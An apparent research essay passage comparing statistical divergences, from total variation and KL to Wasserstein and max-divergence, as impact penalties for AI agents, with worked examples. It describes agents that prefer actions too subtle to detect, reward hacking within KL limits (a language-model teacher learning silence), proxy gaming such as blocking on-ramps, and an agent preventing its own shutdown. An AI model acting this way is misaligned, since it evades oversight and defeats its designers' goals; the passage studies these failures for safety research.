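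A tenfold likelihood ratio has a natural logarithm of 2.30, so reaching it takes about 1,640 years for A and 190 for B. As a check on the figure for A, we would expect 1.6 catastrophes in 1,640 years if the agent acts and 0.16 if it does not.

This quantifies Armstrong and Levinstein's idea that an undetectable agent has a low impact. Their formula also uses a tenfold ratio, but their observer collects facts about one future instead of watching many. For independent facts the arithmetic is the same. The twenty billion yes-or-no variables whose chance of "yes" moves from 50% to 50.001% contribute only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats each but 4 nats together, so the observer would need about 58% of them to reach a tenfold ratio. Armstrong and Levinstein average the ratio instead of its logarithm, which lowers the figure to about 29%. As under TV, A is harder to detect than B, so an agent trying to stay undetected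 would still prefer A.

### Two directions

Swapping the distributions gives KL(Q‖P), which weights the log ratios by the probabilities under inaction. It measures how quickly the observer would become convinced that the agent had *not* acted. A scores 0.00067 nats and B scores 0.0109, 16 times as much. This direction is less sensitive to A because it weights the catastrophe by its probability under inaction, 0.0001.

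The larger difference between the directions is in what makes them infinite. If the action makes possible an outcome that had zero probability under Q, the ratio P/Q has a zero in its denominator and KL(P‖Q) is infinite, however small the new probability. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of releasing a pathogen that could not otherwise exist would make KL(P‖Q) infinite, while KL(Q‖P) would be about 10⁻¹².

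KL(Q‖P) is infinite when the action rules out an outcome that was possible under Q. If an agent removed a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe, KL(Q‖P) would be infinite, but KL(P‖Q) would be only 0.0001 nats. A designer who wants to discourage new dangers without forbidding the removal of old ones should therefore use KL(P‖Q). However, KL(P‖Q) also gives an infinite penalty to actions that introduce harmless new outcomes, and if every useful action has an infinite penalty, the designer can't use the penalty to rank them.

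Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL divergence because it would be infinite for every action. The agent is switched on with probability 1 in one distribution and probability 0 in the other. They suggested bounded divergences instead but left open whether these would work.

Total variation distance (TV) is bounded, but it still gives every action the same score when the outcomes are exact states of the world, so a bound alone does not solve the problem. Coarse-graining, which groups states into cells, keeps KL divergence finite, provided that every cell that is possible with the agent's action is also possible without it.

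### Bounded alternatives

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q each with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q), and averages KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). Every outcome that is possible under P or Q is also possible under M, so both KL terms are finite. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the result, which never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 (*Study notes*, 2025).

The squared Hellinger distance takes square roots before subtracting:

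H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

This form, used in the lecture notes *f-Divergence*, has a maximum of 2. Square roots magnify changes near zero, so moving a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts for much more than moving one from 0.5 to 0.5009.

Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger are more sensitive to A than TV is, but less so than KL(P‖Q). B's score is 13 times A's under Jensen–Shannon and 12 times under squared Hellinger. Both measures also give low scores to new dangers. If the catastrophe had been impossible and an action gave it a probability of 0.0009, KL(P‖Q) would be infinite, while Jensen–Shannon would be about 0.0003 and squared Hellinger about 0.0009, both well below their scores for B.

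### Zeros and near-zeros

Infinite penalties have another problem besides forbidding harmless actions. Arbital describes a proposed penalty of the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable worlds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, objected to the denominator because the agent would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. The resulting rule is that a penalty must not grow faster than the probability of incurring it shrinks.

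KL divergence is infinite when an action makes possible an outcome whose baseline probability is exactly zero, but it can be small when the baseline probability is just above zero. For example, if an action raises an outcome's probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.001, the divergence is only about 0.22 nats, because KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

The difference between zero and a tiny probability therefore matters a great deal, and a learned model can easily get it wrong. Cohen and colleagues point out that when KL divergence is finite, outcomes that are impossible under the reference stay impossible, which they count as an advantage over TV. But this protection depends on having the right reference. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, a model of that person gives it a small probability,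 and an agent copies the model exactly. The agent's divergence from the model is zero, and the trusted person's divergence from the model is small, but the agent's divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related problem with a language model. The agent played a teacher and received a reward when a simulated student's replies had a positive tone. It could diverge from the original language model, Mixtral, by up to 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score. With 10 nats, it did this some of the time. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior that occurs in one of 22,000 conversations into a certainty, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. Mixtral gave silence a higher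 probability than the human conversations it was trained on would have.

Their reference was a model of how people write, whereas an impact penalty needs a model of what happens if the agent does nothing. The same problem arises, because a world model must also give some probability to events it has too little data to rule out. An agent could make such events more likely and incur only a finite penalty, even if they would never actually happen when it does nothing.

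### What a limit on KL divergence allows

To see how far a limit restrains a single event, merge all outcomes into "it happens" and "it does not". If the event has probability q under Q and p under P, then

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P‖Q)

With a KL limit of 0.1 nats, an event that had a one-in-a-million chance can rise to about 1.2%, a 12,000-fold increase. This maximum falls slowly for rarer events, to 0.68% for a one-in-a-billion event and 0.47% for a one-in-a-trillion event. For small limits, the new probability p is roughly the limit divided by log(1/q), where q is the original probability, and that logarithm grows slowly as q shrinks.

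*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar warning about training language models with automatic checkers, which models can "hack" by getting wrong answers accepted. A limit on KL divergence ensures that hacking is rare only if the limit is small and the reference model rarely hacks. Many limits used in practice are too large to ensure this. The 10 nats in the experiment with the silent teacher would allow a one-in-a-million event to happen in most conversations.

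A KL limit can still work better than a TV limit. The tightest KL limit that allows B would also allow an action that raised the average loss by about 43, while the tightest TV limit that allows B would allow an increase of about 500.

### Limiting outputs to limit outcomes

Merging outcomes cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. More generally, passing both distributions through the same process, random or deterministic, cannot increase it, because processing a sample can lose evidence about which distribution it came from but cannot add any. This result is called the data-processing inequality.

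Suppose the agent outputs a message and the world responds to it. Then the KL divergence over outcomes is at most the divergence over messages. This follows from splitting the joint divergence over messages and outcomes in two ways. First, it equals the divergence over messages plus the average divergence over outcomes given the message. The second term is zero because the world responds to a given message in the same way whoever sent it, so the joint divergence equals the divergence over messages. Second, the joint divergence equals the divergence over outcomes plus a term that is never negative, so it is at least as large as the divergence over outcomes.

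This suggests a way to limit an agent's effect on the world without modelling the world. A designer could run a powerful agent alongside a weaker, trusted one and limit the KL divergence of the powerful agent's messages from the trusted agent's. The same limit then applies to the distribution of anything the messages affect, including hurricanes and elections. It doesn't cover effects through other channels, such as the agent's electricity use, and it fails if people react to a message differently because they know which agent wrote it.

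The baseline here cannot be silence, because any message would then be impossible under Q and the divergence would be infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a backup system that sends a random message when the agent is off, although they use it for a different purpose. If the baseline sends 100 random letters and spaces, the divergence for an agent that sends one particular message of that length is 330 nats. A trusted assistant is a far better baseline. If it would have sent the same message one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

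Even 6.9 nats is a loose limit, because it allows the probability of a catastrophe to rise from one in a million to 55%. Most messages with this many nats would not have that effect, but the inequality gives them the same bound as the few that would. It gives only an upper bound on the change in the world, and a long harmless poem can have a higher bound than a one-word order to launch a missile. A limit on outputs is therefore more useful as a backstop than as a measure of impact.

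### Heavy tails

The worst loss in the numerical example is 10,000. When losses can be far larger, even a very small limit on KL divergence may give no useful guarantee about the average loss.

To construct such a case, let the action leave the world alone most of the time. With a small probability ε, it instead draws an outcome from the baseline's own tail, meaning the part of Q where the loss exceeds some large threshold t. If q is the baseline probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most ε log(1/q). A limit of δ nats therefore permits ε = δ / log(1/q), and the average loss rises by at least roughly

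δ × t / log(1/q)

The effect of this construction depends on whether log(1/q) grows as fast as t. Suppose that losses start at 1 and follow a power law, exceeding t with probability q = 1/t³, so the average loss is 1.5. Then log(1/q) is only 3 log t, which grows much more slowly than t. The table shows the effect with a limit of 0.1 nats.

| Threshold t | Baseline chance of a larger loss | Share of futures drawn from the tail | Rise in average loss |
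|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.48% | 7.2 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.24% | 3,600 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 0.16% | 2.4 million |

Reducing the limit to 0.001 nats divides the last column by 100, but raising the threshold can more than offset this. But with an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, which cancels the gain from a higher threshold. If losses were exponentially distributed with the same average of 1.5, no action within 0.1 nats could raise that average by more than 0.78.

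Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. This definition includes power laws and many distributions with milder tails. For any heavy-tailed Q, there is a P with an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from Q as small as one likes. If Q is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits P's average.

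They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to score well with a learned reward model while a KL penalty keeps it near the original. The learned reward equals the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, but are no more useful than it. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal. They found that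 dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the goal and the gap both have light tails, and gave an example of over-optimization when the gap has a heavy tail.

Risk managers met the same difficulty earlier, when testing financial models against the worst alternative within a given divergence. *What's in a ball?* (2015) notes that if the model is heavy-tailed, even the smallest KL limit allows alternatives with an infinite expected value. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that for power laws, the worst-case probability of exceeding x within a KL limit can fall as slowly as 1/log x, which matches the slow decline from 1.2% to 0.47% above.

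How much this matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the quantity is. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. But a reward model's scores are a poor guide to losses in the world, and Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns as an example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Real losses have an upper limit, so the average can't grow forever, but a scale from one death to eight billion covers every row of the table.

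The theorem shows what a KL limit permits but doesn't predict what an agent would choose. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on u bounds the reward. The cap removes the agent's reason to seek extreme rewards, but it doesn't limit the losses the agent might cause while reaching it.

### Chi-squared divergence

One response is to remove the logarithm. The chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio P/Q under P, minus 1:

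χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1 = Σ ( P(x) − Q(x) )² / Q(x)

The catastrophe contributes 0.0009² / 0.0001, or 0.0081, to A's score, which is almost all of it. B scores 0.0278, so the ratio of B's score to A's falls to 3.4. The last column of the table shows the largest rise in average loss that each measure would allow if its limit were set just high enough to permit B.

| Measure | Action A | Action B | B's score ÷ A's | Largest rise in average loss |
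|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 56 | 500 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00067 | 0.0109 | 16 | 113 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.00021 | 0.0029 | 13 | 89 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00047 | 0.0058 | 12 | 73 |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0014 | 0.0122 | 9 | 43 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0081 | 0.0278 | 3.4 | 17 |

Chi-squared also restricts rare events more tightly than KL divergence. With a limit of 0.1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.03% under chi-squared and 1.2% under KL divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change in average loss is at most the square root of the product of χ² and the baseline variance of the loss. For the power law above, the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared limit of 0.1 keeps the rise in average loss below 0.28, whereas the same limit on KL divergence allowed a rise in the millions.

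This guarantee disappears if the baseline variance is infinite, which happens when the probability of exceeding t falls no faster than 1/t². Chi-squared is also much more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's objection than KL divergence is. If an outcome has a baseline probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and an action raises it to 0.001, the chi-squared score is 10⁹⁴. An agent might devote itself to avoiding a trivial side effect just because its world model assigned that side effect a near-zero probability.

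Rényi divergence is a family with an adjustable order that links KL divergence to chi-squared. It equals KL divergence at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2, and becomes max-divergence as the order goes to infinity. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, proved that Rényi divergence of any order above 1 limits the rise in average reward for a class of heavy tails where KL divergence does not. In this class, the probability that the reward exceeds t falls at least as fast as an exponential of some power of t, which excludes power laws.

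They also trained a small language model on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the answers rose and then collapsed during training. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the rating generally rose and levelled off. Some of this improvement may come from the higher orders imposing a heavier penalty, since the penalty had the same weight at every order and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

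*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares chi-squared with KL divergence more broadly. It considers a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward as long as the agent behaves like some base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Optimizing the proxy can break the correlation. In the paper's traffic simulator, where the proxy is average speed, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the motorway stayed clear. The paper proves that, up to scaling, the true reward improves by at least the gain in the proxy minus a term that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

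They then trained agents in five environments with each kind of penalty. For four of the environments, the table gives results for penalties on the distribution of states and actions the agent visits. In the chatbot environment, this is equivalent to penalizing the distribution of the chatbot's answers. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| | Chi-squared | KL divergence | Base policy | No penalty |
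|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −1.15 | −1.25 | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −11.17 | −11.73 | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −47.6 | −48.9 | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.94 | 16.81 | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes (grid world) | 9.17 | 6.86 | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Chi-squared does best in every row, but by a large margin only in the grid world, and for the chatbot its lead is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. When the penalty covered only the states visited, not the actions, KL divergence did better in traffic control and the pandemic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at the weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. Choosing between KL and chi-squared mattered much less than having one of these penalties on what the agent visits.

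In the insulin simulator, penalizing changes in the doses alone did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dosing could push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. This supports comparing outcomes, as an impact penalty does, rather than single actions.

All these experiments used a reference policy that already did the task reasonably well, so an agent that stayed close to it was still doing something useful and familiar. If the reference is inaction, an agent that stays close to it does very little, and some of the outcomes that are rare under inaction are the ones its designers want. A steeper penalty on rare outcomes would also penalize those outcomes more, and the experiments do not measure that effect.

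## What changes when the measure counts how far outcomes move?

Total variation and KL divergence treat outcomes as separate categories. They distinguish a bad year from a catastrophe, but don't account for the catastrophe being a thousand times worse. The Wasserstein distance, W1, also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. For this reason, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses it to test how well language models imitate people's business decisions. Under W1, a simulated order one unit away from a person's order counts as closer than one ten units away.

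Computing W1 starts with a transport plan, which lists how much probability to move from each outcome to each other outcome in order to turn Q into P. The cost of a plan is the total of probability times distance, and W1 is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W1(P, Q) = min Σ π(x, y) d(x, y)

Here π(x, y) is the probability that the plan moves from x to y, and the designer has to supply the ground distance d(x, y). A transport plan is also called a coupling, the term that *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses in its definition. With a finite list of outcomes, finding the optimal plan is a linear program, as *Learn Less, Evolve More* (2026) sets out, and computers routinely solve such problems.

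Suppose the ground distance in the numerical example is the difference in loss. Action A moves 0.0009 of probability over a distance of 10,000, so it scores 9. Action B moves 0.05 over a distance of 10, so it scores 0.5. Action C moves nothing and scores 0. A scores 18 times as much as B, whereas total variation and all the ratio-based measures in the last section's table rank B first.

When outcomes lie on a single scale, we can compute W1 by sorting them, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as comparing quantiles. For example, we can take 10,000 typical rollouts of the baseline and 10,000 of action A, sort each set by loss, and pair them in order. Nine pairs contain an ordinary year and a bad year, and another nine contain a bad year and a catastrophe. In every other pair, the two losses are equal. The gaps add up to 90,000, an average of 9 per pair,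 which is W1.

W1 does not depend on whether outcomes move for better or worse. An action that removed the 0.0001 chance of catastrophe would score 1, twice B's score.

Unlike TV and KL divergence, W1 still measures how far apart P and Q are when they have no outcomes in common. A one-in-a-trillion chance of an otherwise impossible pathogen made KL(P‖Q) infinite, but it raises W1 by only 10⁻¹² times the distance to the pathogen outcome. The temperature of the agent's computer room, which gave all three actions a TV of 0.7, also matters less under W1. If the distance between a warm room and a cold one is 1, and we add this to the difference in loss, A scores 9.7, B scores 1.2 and C scores 0.7. The agent is still penalized for being switched on, but the three actions keep their order. A designer who uses W1 therefore doesn't need to sort worlds into cells, provided that the ground distance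 makes unimportant differences small.

### Weighting long moves more heavily

The Wasserstein distance of order p raises each distance to the power p before adding them up, then takes the p-th root of the total. At order 2, squaring the distances makes long moves count for much more. A scores about 300 and B about 2.2, so the ratio of A's score to B's rises from 18 to 134.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight tiny probabilities should get. Moving a probability ε over a distance D gives a distance of εD under W1 but √ε × D under W2, and √ε shrinks more slowly than ε. An action that raised the chance of catastrophe from 0.0001 to 0.00010005 would score about as much as B under W2, although it would add only 0.0005 to the average loss, a thousandth of what B adds. An agent facing a W2 penalty might accept a lot of routine damage to avoid a change in risk too small for anyone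 to measure.

Raising the order further makes this worse. In the limit, the Wasserstein distance becomes the longest move the plan cannot avoid, whatever its probability. A would then score 9,990 and B would score 10, and A's score would be the same if A moved a trillionth as much probability. Only W1 is proportional to both the probability moved and how far it moves, so it is the natural choice for someone who wants to limit average losses.

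### The largest change in any average

W1 has a second definition that makes no mention of transport:

W1(P, Q) = max ( E_P[f] − E_Q[f] )

The maximum is over all functions f for which f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than the ground distance d(x, y). The two definitions are equal by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025) uses in proofs about training language models on unreliable preference data.

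If a plan moves some probability from x to y, that move changes the average of f by at most the probability times d(x, y). The total change therefore cannot exceed the sum of these products over the plan's moves, whichever f and whichever plan one picks. This proves the easier half of the duality. The harder half is that the best f gives a change equal to the smallest sum any plan can achieve. *From Outcomes to Actions* calls this f by its usual name, the Kantorovich potential. In the example, loss itself is a best f for both A and B, so their scores equal the rises in average loss, 9 and 0.5.

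The second definition gives the designer a much better guarantee than TV or KL divergence. A limit of 0.5 on W1 is just high enough to allow B, and no action within that limit can raise the average loss by more than 0.5. The corresponding bounds were 500 for TV, 43 for KL(P‖Q) and 17 for chi-squared. The guarantee also holds no matter how heavy the tail of Q is.

The guarantee covers only losses that vary no faster than the ground distance. If the true loss varies up to L times as fast, the limit on the average loss is L times as high. If the designer measured distance by damage to buildings, a pandemic that killed millions of people but damaged no buildings would count as close to an ordinary year. L would then be enormous, and the guarantee would be almost useless.

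### Other sets of test functions

This definition also works with other sets of test functions. For any such set, the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q is called an integral probability metric. If the set consists of all functions with values between 0 and 1, this metric is total variation, because the best test function is 1 on the outcomes that the action makes more likely and 0 elsewhere. Choosing between TV and W1 therefore means choosing which functions' averages the action should not change much.

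Another member of the family is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which statisticians like partly because it is easy to estimate from samples. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two outcomes are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when the outcomes are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on a width chosen by the user. The test functions are weighted sums of these similarity scores, with a limit on their overall size, and the maximum has a simple formula:

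MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

As before, X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. If an action moves a probability ε from x to y, and the kernel gives identical outcomes a similarity of 1, the formula reduces to

MMD = ε × √( 2 − 2k(x, y) )

The square root serves as a ground distance. Because a Gaussian kernel is never negative, this distance can't exceed √2, however terrible y is, so action A can't score more than about 0.0013. With a width of 10, B scores 0.044, about 35 times as much as A, and A's score would not change if the catastrophe became a million times worse.

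A wider kernel can reverse the order. With a width of 10,000, A scores 0.0008 and B scores 0.00005. But to choose the width, the designer would have to know roughly how far away the worst outcome is. Any outcome much further away than expected would again count as no worse than one at the edge of the kernel's range.

An unbounded kernel doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The energy distance is, up to a constant factor, a squared MMD with an unbounded kernel, and it ranked A below B. When an action moves probability from one outcome to another, the square root of the energy distance grows only with the square root of the distance between those outcomes. A would outrank B only if the catastrophe were more than about 3,100 times as far from an ordinary year as a bad year is, and in the example it is 1,000 times as far.

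### A set of utility functions

The test functions can also be utility functions, as in the penalty of Armstrong and Levinstein that takes the largest change in any expected utility. They call it a measure of "importance", because it asks how much it matters whether the AI was switched on:

R = max | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X) |

The maximum is over utility functions u′ in a chosen set and over sets of facts S drawn from a larger collection. If S is empty, the measure is an integral probability metric, and it equals W1 when the chosen set contains every utility function that varies no faster than some ground distance.

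Conditioning on facts about the outcome makes the penalty more sensitive to rare events. Suppose some harmless event has a probability of 0.0003 whether or not the agent acts, and let S be the fact that exactly one of this event and the catastrophe happened. Given S, the chance of catastrophe is 25% without the agent and 77% under action A. A utility function of range 1 that depends only on whether the catastrophe happens therefore gives A a score of 0.52. For B, no fact about the outcome can produce a difference above 0.12, so A ranks first even though the utility functions all have the same range.

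This sensitivity has the same drawback as W2's. With a suitable fact, any tenfold increase would score 0.52, including one from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹. So would a tenfold increase in something harmless, unless the set of utility functions excludes harmless things.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could choose the set of utility functions. The set must exclude any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on. Letting the AI choose the functions seems risky, since it would be free to cause any effects they failed to measure. It would be safer for people to choose the set and for the AI only to suggest additions.

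### Preserving the ability to reach goals

The best-known impact penalties also compare averages over a chosen set of functions, each of which measures how well the agent could achieve some goal from a given state of the world.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats reaching each state as a separate goal. The reachability of state s is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains don't offset losses. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact.

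*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the states with arbitrary reward functions. Its penalty adds up how much the action changes the reward the agent could obtain under each function, compared with doing nothing for one step. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could prevent the shutdown without penalty, because staying on increases the reward it could obtain.

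The link with integral probability metrics takes one line of algebra. Let V(s) be the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under one of these functions, and let P and Q be the distributions of the next state with the action and without it. If reward depends only on the state, the current reward is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

penalty = γ Σ | E_P[V] − E_Q[V] |

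To compute the penalty, Turner and colleagues sum the differences over the reward functions and divide by a scaling term. An integral probability metric would take the largest difference instead. The penalty is not strictly a divergence, because it can be zero when P and Q differ in ways that none of the functions detect.

This form works in a stochastic world because it averages over chance before subtracting. If action C leaves the distribution of the next state unchanged, it scores zero. The 2018 penalty from Krakovna and colleagues instead subtracts the value of a single baseline state from the value of a single actual state. Suppose that a passer-by breaks a vase 10% of the time, and that one goal is worth 1 with the vase intact and 0 without it. If the two states come from independent runs, the vase is broken in exactly one of them 18% of the time. An agent that did nothing would then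 have an average penalty of 0.18 for that goal if the penalty counts both gains and losses. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the method for projecting the baseline forward assumed a deterministic environment.

The future-task method that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020 has a similar limitation. It compares the agent with a copy that has done nothing, has both pursue a later goal, and rewards the agent according to when the slower of the two reaches it. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. When chance is involved, the slower of two independent runs takes longer on average than either run alone, so the agent loses reward even if it has changed nothing. For example, if each takes one step or three with equal probability and γ is 0.9, the average reward is 0.77, compared with 0.81 if the two always took the same time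 as each other.

The result also depends on whose abilities the measure counts. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that attainable utility preservation and the basic future-task method both use only value functions that are possible for the agent itself, so they depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent changes the password to someone's account. The agent can change it back, so it has lost almost none of its own options, but the person has lost access. A designer could account for that loss by including value functions for people, but would then need a model of what people can do and want.

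### Where does the ground distance come from?

W1 ranked A above B because the ground distance was the loss, and a designer who knew the loss would hardly need an impact penalty. With any other ground distance, A's score is 0.0009 times the distance from an ordinary year to a catastrophe, and B's is 0.05 times the distance from an ordinary year to a bad one. A therefore ranks first only if the catastrophe is more than about 56 times as far from an ordinary year as the bad year is. TV scored B about 56 times as high as A, so whether W1 reverses TV's ranking depends entirely on the ground distance.

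Physical distance is unsuitable as the ground distance. Naiff and Goel report an example that shows why, in which an AI slightly shifts the planets' orbits. If the ground distance is mass times distance moved, moving the Earth by one nanometre counts for slightly more than carrying every human body ten kilometres.

Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is "probably not possible". She mentioned Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People wouldn't mind if the water was ordinary, but they might if it was special in some way. Two spills can look almost identical but differ greatly in importance, so no purely physical ground distance could reliably separate them.

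The experiments with random goals seem to suggest the opposite. Turner and colleagues drew their reward functions at random, so these contained no information about what people want, but the agents still avoided side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. Five random functions were enough in that environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random function was enough to avoid many side effects in more complicated worlds.

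These results are encouraging, but the designers had already built information about what people value into the worlds. A gridworld state records where the crate is but not the air currents around it, so even a random function of the state depends only on things the designers thought worth including. If the agent described the world atom by atom, a random function would mostly depend on the positions of air molecules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds that attainable utility preservation offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight and no formal guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety target.

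Krakovna's reply to the objection is that a measure doesn't have to be independent of values. Designers can put human preferences into the description of the world or into the weights on different options. Her two papers suggest learning the weights on states, or the distribution of future tasks, from human feedback. This raises the question of why designers shouldn't just learn human values and drop the penalty. She wasn't certain, but suggested that a separate low-impact term would make the agent's objective easier to interpret. People could inspect a table of ground distances and argue about its entries, which would be much harder with a single learned reward.

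Naiff and Goel give further reasons why learning impact may be easier than learning values. People who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is momentous. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. When people disagree about impact, one can take the larger of their estimates. This works well with W1 because the larger of two ground distances is also a distance. The resulting guarantee covers every loss that varies no faster than at least one person's distance.

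They also argue that a measure can safely overestimate impact, since this would only constrain the agent more than necessary. This holds for a fixed limit on what the agent may do, but it can fail for a penalty that the agent uses to choose between actions. Suppose a cautious designer set the distance from an ordinary year to a bad year at 200 instead of 10. B would score 10 and A would still score 9, so the agent would now prefer A, which makes the catastrophe ten times as likely. The choice depends on the ratio between distances, and exaggerating small harms distorts that ratio as much as understating large ones.

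### Capping the distance

A designer who isn't sure how bad the worst outcomes are may want to cap the ground distance, so that everything beyond some point counts as equally far away. A cap keeps the penalty finite and prevents one extreme outcome from dominating it. The table shows how the cap affects the ranking.

| Measure | Action A | Action B | A's score ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 300 | 2.2 | 134 |
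| W1 | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| W1, distances capped at 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| W1, distances capped at 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| W1, distances capped at 10 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Total variation | 0.0009 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | 0.0013 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

A's score drops below B's when the cap is less than about 556. At a cap of 10, any two different outcomes are 10 or almost 10 apart, and both scores are exactly ten times their TV. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) suggests a fixed distance between all pairs when there is no natural way to say how far apart two actions are. This default makes the score a multiple of TV again.

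Experiments have already shown the effect of a cap. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested several penalties, including unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of its way, every possible push was irreversible. Agents with this penalty took the shortest route and left the box stuck in a corner, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties pushed it to a place where they could still move it.

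Relative reachability only partly removes the cap. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases, where breaking one scores 0.5 because it makes half of the four possible states unreachable. The same reasoning applies to any number of vases, since each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking two vases scores 0.75, ten scores 0.999, and a hundred scores almost exactly 1, so the first break adds about as much to the score as the other ninety-nine together. Attainable utility with a separate goal for each vase would make the penalty for breaking a hundred vases a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, but somebody would have to decide that the goals should count vases.

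## Which measures respond to a small rise in the chance of catastrophe?

W1 ranked action A above action B only because its ground distance put the catastrophe far enough away. Max-divergence ranks them the same way without using any distances:

D∞(P‖Q) = log max ( P(x) / Q(x) )

This measure is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the action raises any outcome's probability. Action A makes the catastrophe ten times as likely and scores log 10, or 2.30. Action B's largest factor is 1.5, for the bad year, so it scores 0.41. Action C scores 0.

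The factor for a set of outcomes is a weighted average of its members' factors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Limiting max-divergence to log k therefore guarantees that no event becomes more than k times as likely as it would be if the agent did nothing. KL divergence gives only weak protection. With a limit of 0.1, a one-in-a-million event can rise to 1.2% under KL divergence and 0.03% under chi-squared, but only to 1.1 in a million under max-divergence.

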